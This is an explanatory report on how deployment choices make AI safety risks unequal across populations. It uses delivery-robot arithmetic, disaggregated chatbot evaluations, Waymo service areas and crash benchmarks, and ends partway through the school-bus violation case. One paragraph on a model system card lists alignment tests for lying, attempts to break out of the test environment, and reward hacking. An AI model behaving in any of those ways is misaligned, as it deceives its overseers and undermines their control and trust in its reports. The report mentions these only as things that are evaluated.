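# How AI deployment choices spread safety risks unevenly across populations

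## How a good average can hide unequal risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive taxis, search police photographs, warn nurses about patients who may be deteriorating, and answer questions from the public. Developers usually describe a system's safety with one figure for everyone, such as crashes per million miles or the percentage of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. That figure can be correct overall and still misrepresent the risk to some people. Part of the reason is that companies, hospitals and police forces decide where and for whom to use a system, which settings to use, and how to maintain it. These decisions, called deployment choices, can leave one part of the population in more danger than another. Researchers in transport, medicine and machine learning have measured these differences, but they mostly use different terms, so a few common definitions are needed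 first.

### Risk, exposure and the average rate

Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the two, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Severity matters because two groups can have the same number of collisions but very different injuries. Most published data count events, so they reflect severity only when deaths and minor injuries are counted separately.

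Exposure is how often a person or group meets the system, for example in trips, searches or conversations. Harms in one group divided by that group's exposure give the group rate. All harms divided by all exposure give the average rate. If group $g$ suffers $H_g$ harms over an exposure of $E_g$, and $E$ is everyone's exposure together, then

$$\text{average rate} = \frac{\sum_g H_g}{E} = \sum_g \frac{E_g}{E} \times \frac{H_g}{E_g}$$

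The average risk is the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its share of the exposure. A group with a small share therefore has little influence on the average, however high its rate is.

Suppose a company's delivery robots make 10 million trips a year, 3% of them in one district. The robots injure 5 people per 100,000 trips in the district and 1 per 100,000 elsewhere. That makes 15 injuries in the district and 97 elsewhere, or an average of 1.12 per 100,000 trips. If the district were as safe as everywhere else, the average would be 1.00. A yearly count of about 100 injuries varies by 10 or so through chance alone, so a manager watching the average could easily mistake the increase for noise. Yet the district has 13% of the injuries on 3% of the trips. The ratio between the two group rates is 5, and the gap, the difference between them, is 4 per 100,000 trips.

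The average can even improve while the district becomes more dangerous. Suppose a software update cuts the injury rate elsewhere by a fifth, to 0.8, but doubles it in the district, to 10. The average still falls from 1.12 to 1.08, so the company can truthfully say that its fleet is safer overall.

Districts can rank differently on safety depending on the unit of exposure. Injuries per trip is a suitable measure of how safely the robots drive, but someone who lives on a street that the robots use all day will care more about injuries per resident.

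An accuracy figure that combines different kinds of error can also hide unequal risk. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists a medical model's results for subgroups of patients. Among men with a high body mass index, the model was right 89% of the time, but its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it identified, was only 10%, plus or minus ten percentage points. Few patients in the subgroup had the condition (about 7%, going by the published figures), so a model that nearly always answers "healthy" is nearly always right, even though it misses most of the patients who have the condition.

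### Four choices that make risk unequal

The most visible choice is where to introduce a system. A robotaxi company chooses the area where it accepts rides, and a hospital decides whether to buy a prediction tool. People in the places that adopt a system get both its benefits and its harms.

Another choice is whom to test on. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, draws a parallel with medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on light-skinned people. In a 2020 study that Gaikwad cites, Black patients had dangerously low oxygen despite a normal reading nearly three times as often as white patients. The calibration was sound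 for the people in the sample but didn't reveal errors for anyone else, and doctors had used the devices for decades before the study.

Many systems produce a score, and somebody also has to set the threshold above which the system reports a match or raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but causes more false alarms. Using the same threshold for everybody does not give every group the same error rates, because scores can run higher in one group than in another for reasons unrelated to whether a case is real.

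Risk also depends on how well each operator maintains its system. Vendors change their software, patients and streets change, and faults that engineers believed they had fixed come back. An operator whose staff compare the system's output with what actually happened has a chance of noticing these problems, but one without such staff may be running a worse system under the same product name.

These choices overlap with an older list in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), which traces harms to stages in building and using a machine-learning system. Representation bias comes from how developers define and sample the population they build from. Evaluation bias comes from testing on the wrong people or with the wrong measure, and deployment bias comes from using a finished system, or interpreting its output, in ways that do not suit it. *Bias in Automated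 Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises the full scheme as seven sources, including historical bias, which a system takes over from the world as it already is. Upkeep is not among the seven. The older list helps explain how a system goes wrong, while the four choices are more useful for asking who could have decided differently.

### Harm from a system and lack of its protection

A system can hurt people, and its absence can leave people exposed to a danger it would have reduced. These are different inequalities, so they need different comparisons.

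The delivery robots might have replaced vans that injured 8 people per 100,000 trips everywhere. With the robots' rate at 1 in most of the city and 5 in the district, everyone would be safer than before, but a risk that used to be equal would now be five times as high in the district as elsewhere. Moral theories of distribution differ on whether this inequality is grounds for complaint. If the company responded to criticism by withdrawing its robots from the district, the vans would return and the rate there would rise from 5 back to 8. The company's own average rate would still fall from 1.12 to 1.00, because it would no longer include the district.

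A group with no exposure to the system has no group rate and does not appear in the operator's statistics. To see what the group is missing, an analyst has to estimate what its risk would have been with the system in place. This is harder than counting injuries, because the analyst has to assume that the system would work as well for that group as it does where the operator has already tried it.

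*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a survey of ways to measure the ethical effects of AI, makes a similar distinction between allocative harm, where a system distributes information, resources or opportunities in a way that disadvantages some people, and quality-of-service harm, where the service itself is worse for some people. Lack of protection is close to allocative harm, except that a company's choice of service area or a hospital's budget determines who is protected, and the system may not have made any decision.

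### Alignment evaluations, system cards and the single score

For chatbots and the large language models behind them, the closest equivalent to a crash rate comes from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended and avoids harm, rather than how capable it is. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on a new model's tests and safeguards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on these published results, partly because doing so takes no computing of their own. Most readers will never learn what the developer leaves out of the card.

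A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Under alignment, the company looked for lying, attempts to break out of the closed computing environment used for testing, and reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task by exploiting how it is scored. The card for the next version, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has much the same layout.

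In a separate part of the card, Anthropic pools the model's answers to harmful requests, which cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, into a single "overall harmless response rate". For Fable 5.1, the rate was 94.67% through the programming interface with no added instructions, and 99.53% on Anthropic's own website, where a standing set of safety instructions accompanies every conversation. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high through the programming interface (5.33% against 0.47%). Graders were deliberately strict, and neither figure includes the further monitoring that Anthropic adds for real users. Even so, a firm that builds an app on the model without writing safety instructions makes a deployment choice for everyone who uses the app.

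Pooling results across languages can hide differences in risk, as in the delivery robot example. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, a failure rate of 2% in one language and a little over 0.2% in the other six would also average 0.47%. This pattern is hypothetical, and the pooled rate can't confirm it or rule it out. The card has separate tables for some topics, including child safety and self-harm, but Anthropic also combines all languages in the single-prompt tests on those topics. In addition, a pooled rate weights each group by its share of the test prompts, which the testers choose and which may be far from the group's share of real conversations.

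Single scores persist because a buyer comparing ten models wants one number for each, and because a pooled result has a smaller margin of error than any of its parts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of the public leaderboards that rank language models, argues that overall scores often obscure differences between subject areas, demographic groups and purposes. A pass rate also counts minor and serious failures equally, so *SHARP* (2026) and similar proposals use tail measures, which describe the worst outcomes. Even the label "harmful" on a single test item can come from averaging people's judgments. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws on a study in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did, so a label decided by majority vote depends partly on who votes.

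Instead of giving only an average, testers can report results separately for each group, which is called a disaggregated evaluation. Developers seldom publish one in any detail. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers had issued with new models, giving 0 where a topic was absent, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret. For differences in performance between groups, the average in each of the first three quarters of 2025 was between 0.55 and 0.82, below the score for a vague mention. Some developers averaged much higher, including the research collaboration BigScience (2.33) and the company Cohere (2.0). The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, so a low score is not evidence that a model treats people unequally. One interviewee explained the pattern by saying that companies include toxic output in their risk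 models because it embarrasses them, while uneven performance is less of a threat to their reputation.

### What counts as the result of a choice

Group rates can differ even if nobody chose badly. The task may be harder for one group, or that group may have been worse off before the system was deployed. For example, the robots' district may already have had dangerous junctions.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even a perfect predictor, given unlimited and representative data, will generally perform unequally when the groups differ. In an invented example, every patient in one group has either a 5% or a 95% chance of an illness, while every patient in another has either a 40% or a 60% chance. Even the best possible yes-or-no forecast is wrong for 5% of the first group and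 40% of the second.

They propose a check to run alongside the ordinary comparison. Suppose that a hospital tool performs worse for rural patients, who are also older. The analyst takes the results for all patients and reweights them until the mix of ages matches that of the rural patients. Then

$$T_a = (\text{performance in group } a) - (\text{reweighted performance of everyone})$$

If $T_a$ is close to zero, age statistically accounts for the gap; otherwise, something else contributes to it. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US Census Bureau survey data, splitting the results by race and ethnicity. People's other recorded characteristics accounted for more of the differences when the task was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 than when it was to predict who had public health insurance.

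As its inventors acknowledge, the method can hide a defect in the tool. If the developers trained the tool on too few old people, it will work poorly for all old people, and reweighting by age will make the rural gap disappear while the defect remains. A gap that age seems to explain may therefore still result from a developer's decision. When the data are unrepresentative, both the ordinary comparison and the refined one can mislead unless the analyst knows how the selection happened.

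A rougher but often more practical test is whether the gap would change if the operator decided differently while the people and the task stayed the same. Fog makes the task harder for every camera, but the operator chooses whether to send out vehicles that rely on cameras alone on foggy mornings. Many real gaps come from both the difficulty of the task and the operator's choices. It is hard to tell how much each contributes without a comparison from before the system arrived or from a place where the operator chose differently.

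Each of the seven cases that follow has measured results and shows a different choice, or the same kind of choice in a different setting. Robotaxi service areas show the effect of where a company starts, and robotaxis near school buses show the effect of upkeep after a repair. Pedestrian detection shows the effect of whose pictures the developers used, and police face search shows the effect of a threshold. The case on hospital prediction tools is about who can afford to check them. The two chatbot cases are about which languages and users the developers had in mind when they tested. A case qualified only if someone had measured a gap, so the seven cannot show how common unequal risk is across AI as a whole.

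## Robotaxi service areas: who gets the safer car

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports crash rates far below those of human drivers in the same cities. If those rates are right, Waymo's choice of service area determines who gets both the added safety and the risk of the cars' mistakes.

### How a company draws the map

Waymo enters a city in stages. In Munich it planned to begin by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Next, the specialists leave the car and only employees ride, a step that Waymo announced in July 2026 for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo then admits people who have signed up, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston the sign-up stage lasted from February to August 2026 and admitted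 more than 100,000 riders. Some roads open later than others. When Waymo opened Dallas's streets to everyone, it was still preparing to test driverless cars on the city's freeways.

Permits limit where a robotaxi company can offer rides. In California, the company needs one from the Department of Motor Vehicles to drive in an area and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers there. Waymo received the first on 21 November 2025, according to its letter to the commission, and the second in August 2026. Together they cover the whole Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo said it would not launch in all of these places at once. In California, then, Waymo chooses how much of the permitted area to serve. In London, by contrast,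 Waymo had scheduled commercial service for September 2026, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026) reports that it still had no permit by the middle of that month.

Some streets within the permitted area are harder to drive than others. Waymo's early San Francisco service left out downtown, where Uber and Lyft carried the most passengers. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* attributed this to narrow streets crowded with pedestrians, cyclists and building work. The five metropolitan areas in Waymo's crash statistics get little snow, so the statistics contain almost no evidence about driving in snow.

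Money also affects where robotaxis operate. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) models the service area as a profit problem, in which a company picks the parts of the road network to serve with limited vehicle time and a limited infrastructure budget. When vehicles are scarce, spending more on infrastructure hardly raises profit, because there are no spare cars to use it. A company in that position has good reason to keep its cars where trips are frequent. Cars also have to return to a depot to charge, so they drive more miles without a fare when they serve districts far from it.

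These decisions had taken Waymo to 14 cities by early September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (MATR, 2026) reported a fleet of over 4,000 vehicles giving more than 500,000 rides a week. Waymo opened in Las Vegas later that month. In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles across five of its markets, an expansion that *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) compared to Tesla's entire service area in Houston. Tesla had started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025. Amazon-owned Zoox was offering free rides in San Francisco, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*, and was starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai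 and WeRide were running driverless taxis in several large cities by the end of 2025, including Wuhan, Beijing and Guangzhou. Waymo's published record is detailed enough to compare cities.

### What the crash figures show

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that their rate of crashes causing any injury was 82% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. The company counts all crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to people both inside and outside its cars. It doesn't yet have enough miles to judge deaths separately. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

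The benefit varies a great deal between cities. In the release that runs through March 2026, Waymo gives San Francisco a benchmark of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars a rate of 0.70, which is 90% lower. For Los Angeles the figures are 2.42 and 0.91, a reduction of 62%. Subtracting gives the number of injury crashes avoided per million miles:

$$\text{San Francisco: } 7.25 - 0.70 = 6.55 \qquad \text{Los Angeles: } 2.42 - 0.91 = 1.51$$

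Each mile Waymo drove in San Francisco therefore avoided more than four times as much harm as a mile in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from human driving, which is much more dangerous in San Francisco, so replacing it there prevents more injuries. Waymo's own rates in the two cities differ by only 0.21.

The June figures cover more miles and show the same pattern. The table lists them for all five areas, along with the number of avoided crashes, calculated from Waymo's rates and mileage.

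| Area | Miles (millions) | Human benchmark, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes avoided per million miles | Share of all avoided injury crashes | Airbag crashes avoided per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 6.04 | 59% | 1.61 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 5.63 | 6% | 2.54 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 2.73 | 7% | 2.08 |
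| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 1.63 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 15% | 1.02 |

San Francisco accounted for 30% of Waymo's miles but 59% of the injury crashes avoided, while Phoenix accounted for 34% of the miles and only 15% of the avoided crashes. Waymo's national figure for injuries prevented could therefore have been much higher or lower if the same cars had driven the same total distance but split it differently between cities.

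The ranking is uncertain because it changes in the last column, which counts crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. By that measure, a robotaxi mile in Atlanta or Austin prevents more crashes than one in San Francisco. One possible explanation is that San Francisco has many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which hurt people without setting off an airbag. Another is that police there record more minor injuries than police elsewhere. Waymo's city table doesn't have enough detail to distinguish between these explanations. Los Angeles and Phoenix rank lowest on both measures, so the finding that location matters is better supported than the exact order of the cities.

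The table also shows that injury risk is more equal across cities on the miles Waymo drives than it is for human drivers. The human injury rate is 3.4 times as high in the most dangerous area as in the least dangerous, while Waymo's highest rate is about 1.7 times its lowest.

### The reweighted benchmark

A fair comparison needs human drivers on the same streets. Crash rates are usually higher in dense districts, and robotaxis spend much of their time there because that is where people ask for rides. Waymo therefore uses a method like the reweighting by age in the previous section, with places instead of ages. It divides the map into small cells, works out the human crash rate in each, and weights each rate by the share of its own miles that fall in the cell:

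$$B = \sum_c \frac{W_c}{W} \times \frac{C_c}{V_c}$$

Here $C_c$ is the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed in cell $c$, $V_c$ is the distance people drove there, $W_c$ is the distance Waymo drove there, and $W$ is Waymo's total distance.

Suppose human drivers crash 8 times per million miles downtown and 2 times per million miles in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 3.2 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi company does 70% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, human drivers with the same mix of miles would crash 6.2 times per million miles. If the robotaxis crash 3 times per million miles, their crash rate is 6% lower than the citywide human average, but 52% lower than the rate for human drivers with the same mix of miles.

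The human benchmark is weighted by where Waymo's cars drive, so it changes when the service area does. Between the March and June releases, Waymo's Bay Area mileage grew by 15.3 million and the benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71. If Waymo left the underlying human data unchanged, the added miles had a benchmark of only about 4.3, which would fit with growth into quieter suburbs. Serving more of a region can therefore conflict with preventing the most injuries per mile.

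The method has limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. The data on human mileage are annual averages, so the company can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If its cars drive a larger share of their miles late at night than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates the benefit.

Police also never hear about many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so in every city it divides the police count for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without that correction, the June reduction would be about 85% instead of 90% in San Francisco, and about 49% instead of 65% in Los Angeles. Some correction is clearly right, because Waymo has to report even very minor crashes and human drivers often don't. But underreporting may differ from place to place, and the Los Angeles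 result is more sensitive to it.

### Do service areas favour richer districts?

Critics who compared Waymo's Los Angeles service map with a map of incomes found that the service covered prosperous areas such as Santa Monica and West Los Angeles but largely left out South Los Angeles. The service area has since grown, but not in a way that answers the complaint. Lambert says the October 2026 extension runs down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance, all of which are better off than Los Angeles County as a whole. The San Diego extension is more mixed, since it includes both La Jolla, one of the city's richest districts, and middle-income Clairemont.

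Comparing a map of a robotaxi service area with a map of income gives only weak evidence for or against the claim that companies favor richer neighborhoods. The service area includes both rich and poor streets, and its boundary doesn't show how often a car comes when someone requests one. The comparison also can't separate income from the other factors a company considers. A better test would compare all census tracts in the permitted area to see whether richer tracts were more likely to be inside the boundary than poorer tracts with similar density and demand for rides. Good evidence of that kind is missing for the service areas of late 2026.

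Waymo offers some of the data needed to estimate how many injuries its cars prevent in poor, middle-income and rich districts. Its file gives human crashes, human mileage and Waymo's own mileage for each map cell in its five main areas. Researchers could combine these figures with census incomes. The estimate would be based on where crashes happen, and the people hurt in them may live elsewhere, but it would be much better than comparing coloured maps.

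California also requires robotaxi companies to report on service to disadvantaged communities and on wheelchair-accessible rides. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) describes the public versions of these reports as highly redacted because the companies claim confidentiality. Abdelhalim had to rely on monthly statewide totals, which don't show differences between neighbourhoods. Most public evidence on disabled riders is anecdotal. When Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone, it quoted an officer of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas, who welcomed the service as a gain in independence for blind riders. Waymo chose to publish that endorsement, and it doesn't address access for people who need a ramp.

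Price can exclude people who live inside the service area. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a local blog report, put Waymo's fares 10–27% above those of Uber and Lyft. This is weak evidence, and fares change quickly. But if the estimate is roughly right, robotaxis could drive through a poor district all day while few of its residents ride in them.

The choice of service area matters more because road deaths are already unequal. Waymo's *How Autonomous Driving Could Progress Mobility Equity* acknowledges that pedestrian deaths are often higher in low-income communities. In Washington, D.C., lower-income neighbourhoods have about eight times as many traffic deaths as the wealthiest area, although this figure isn't adjusted for population or traffic. A service area that excluded poor districts might therefore exclude the streets where safer cars would help most.

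Service areas could also favour poorer people, because demand draws robotaxis towards dense city centres, where crash rates are high and many poor people live or work. A company that considers only fares might therefore still send its cars to some of the most dangerous streets. The claim that service areas favour the rich is plausible for Los Angeles but not established for robotaxis in general.

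### Where the cars go inside the boundary

People inside a service area benefit little if they can't get a car. Fleet software positions idle vehicles, usually to match expected requests. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025), a review of research on controlling such fleets, concludes that this software will favour trips that earn more in less time unless it is explicitly designed to account for equity.

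*Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how unequal service could reinforce itself. Idle cars move to busy areas, waits grow longer in quiet ones, and people there stop asking for rides. The software then predicts even less demand in those areas and sends fewer cars. In New York the quiet areas tend to be the poorer ones, so poor residents would lose service without anyone intending it.

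The team argued that this loop exists but did not measure it. They simulated 2,000 ordinary ride-hailing cars in Manhattan on one day in June 2019 and tried a fairer way of predicting demand and moving the cars. It reduced the standard deviation of waiting times between zones, a measure of how far they typically differ from the average, by 6.48%, from 22.5 seconds to 21.1. The average wait stayed at about 90 seconds. The change is too small to matter to riders, but the problem is hard to find in Manhattan because almost every part of it is busy. The simulation left out the Bronx and Brooklyn, which the team gave as examples of poor areas with little demand.

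*Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (2026) reports larger differences in a simulation of a driverless fleet and a regulator. Without regulation, the operator's service fell short mainly in four southern regions with low demand and price-sensitive customers. In two of them, more trips started than ended, which made them less attractive to serve, probably because the operator had to send in empty cars. The shortfall spread during the evening rush. When the regulator charged the operator for poor service and adjusted the charge as conditions changed, most of the afternoon shortfall disappeared. Higher penalties brought smaller and smaller improvements and took a growing share of the operator's profit, so a real regulator would have to decide how much lost profit to accept for more equal service.

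Average travel times can hide slow rides for passengers in some areas. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated driverless fleets on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. They compared trips of similar length and found clusters of neighbouring zones where journeys were repeatedly slower than expected. The differences grew as traffic increased, and they depended more on where a trip started than on where it ended. The team had no income data, so we don't know whether the slow zones are poor ones. They also started all the trips at once as a stress test, which probably made congestion worse than on an ordinary day.

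A fleet with a different purpose can have the opposite effect. Ng, Raymer and colleagues (2025), in *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services*, modelled Greater Chicago with shared driverless cars that carried people to train and bus lines or directly to their destinations. They measured how many jobs people could reach within 45 or 60 minutes. The cars generally narrowed the gaps between areas, especially where public transport had been poor, and improved equity more when planners prioritised low-income districts. Because the planners in the model were not trying to profit from each trip, the comparison suggests that poor service in quiet districts comes from the operator's goals rather than from driverless cars themselves.

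### Empty miles and people who never ride

Riders are only some of the people who encounter a robotaxi. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars had a passenger on board for only 53.6% of the 86 million miles the company reported in California from August 2023 to December 2025. For the other 40 million or so miles, they were waiting for a request or driving to a pickup. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. Human ride-hailing drivers aren't much more efficient. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that they drive over 40% of their miles without a paying passenger.

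Robotaxis affect the safety of pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers whether or not they are carrying passengers, and Waymo's figures suggest that the effect is mostly good. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, which puts them 93% below the benchmark. The reductions were 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Together these three groups account for about a fifth of all the injury crashes avoided, and they benefit without paying a fare. Waymo doesn't break down the pedestrian figure by age or skin tone, although researchers have tested pedestrian detectors for differences in both. Its weakest result is for front-to-rear collisions, which were 48% below the benchmark and make up about half of the injury crashes its cars still have.

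Empty cars also complicate the injury statistics because they have no occupants to hurt. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is on board, fell by the same 82%. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole improvement, though they may explain a little of it.

A robotaxi's effect on safety also depends on what it replaces. Someone who takes their own car to shops a mile away drives one mile, while a robotaxi making the same trip drives 1.87 miles on the California average, because it also drives empty before and after. At the June rates, that works out to 1.25 injury crashes per million passenger miles in San Francisco, still 81% below the human benchmark, and 1.60 in Los Angeles, only 36% below. This calculation is rough, since the share of empty miles may differ between the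 two cities and human drivers also cover extra distance looking for parking. If the rider would otherwise have walked or taken an existing bus, nearly all of the robotaxi's miles are additional and create a small new risk for people along the route.

Nobody outside the companies can tell where robotaxis drive most of their empty miles. A disproportionate share is probably on streets near depots and on the way to busy districts, and residents of those streets may rarely take a robotaxi.

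### Who bears the risk of a pilot

Before a company can build up a safety record like Waymo's, people have to share the road with its unproven cars. In December 2016, Uber refused to apply for a California test permit, lost its test cars' registrations there, and moved the cars from San Francisco to Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

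The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had switched off the car manufacturer's own emergency brake whenever the test system was driving. The human operator, who was supposed to catch such failures, had been watching a television programme on a phone.

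The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and insufficient oversight by Arizona. Several of these were deployment choices. Uber chose a state with few requirements, and its engineers chose a setting that made the ride smoother but delayed braking. Herzberg was neither a customer nor an employee and had no say in either decision.

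One death eight years ago isn't enough to estimate the risk of today's pilots, and Waymo's procedures differ from Uber's. Waymo's published figures count only miles without a human driver, so they leave out the supervised testing that comes first in each new city. They also cover only five metropolitan areas, because the company hasn't driven far enough in the others for a statistical comparison. People in the newest cities therefore have the least evidence about the cars on their streets. But keeping the cars out would also leave people at greater risk if the cars are as much safer than human drivers as they appear to be. Waymo's injury rate varied little across the first five areas, which is the best reason to expect similar results in Denver, although none of those areas has winters like Denver's.

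## Robotaxis and school buses: a fix that did not hold

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. State laws require other drivers to wait until the arm folds back, because children may be crossing the road. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses with their stop arms out. The company's injury crash rate was far below that of human drivers, but it did not reflect this danger, which fell mainly on children.

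### The Atlanta video and the first inquiry

In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, as Wessling (2025) recounts in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on 17 October. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. The car had no safety operator on board.

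Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible to the car (Korosec, 2025, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). This explains why the car started the manoeuvre better than why it then drove along the side where the stop arm was out. NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

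### How an update caused the defect

Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025. Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and by mid-September it had installed the release widely. After the change, a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

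According to Waymo, the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The defect came from combining the two, so it was a maintenance fault in which an update to one part of the software made another part unsafe.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes waiting for a school bus over getting out of the way.

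Waymo decided on 2 December to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The vehicles already had the new software, so the recall required no further repair. The company linked the defect to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and said that no collisions had resulted.

### What the school districts counted

Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass them illegally. On 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had committed 19 violations since the school year began, or 1.5 a week (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*). Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) and Education Week (2026) later published higher totals.

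| Date of count | Austin | Atlanta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | not given | Austin ISD |
| 5 December 2025 | 20 | 6 (published 6 January 2026) | Campus Safety |
| Late January 2026 | 23 | 9 since May 2025 | Education Week |

Some later reports still use the older totals. A Reuters story of 9 November 2026, published in Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, gives 19 for Austin and 6 for Atlanta.

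The Austin letter says that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so these five cases don't prove that it failed, but the violations continued after that date. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions another on 1 December, and The Washington Times (2025) reported on 12 December that Austin officials knew of at least three since the update.

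Going by the Austin counts, the fix seems to have helped. The district recorded four more violations in the roughly nine weeks after its letter. If holidays took up three of those weeks, that is about 0.7 violations per school week, less than half the earlier rate.

The defect in the recall report may not have caused all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations across all cities, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, some of which may not have led to citations. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, so any incident from that month would predate the August software.

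Waymo and school staff also tested the software together in a parking lot. A School Transportation News article on file with the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. The school official who supplied the buses said "another two or three violations" followed.

### Violations after the recall

The best-documented violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video. Just before 8 a.m., a bus was picking up pupils on an Austin street with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

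The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus while the question was pending. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

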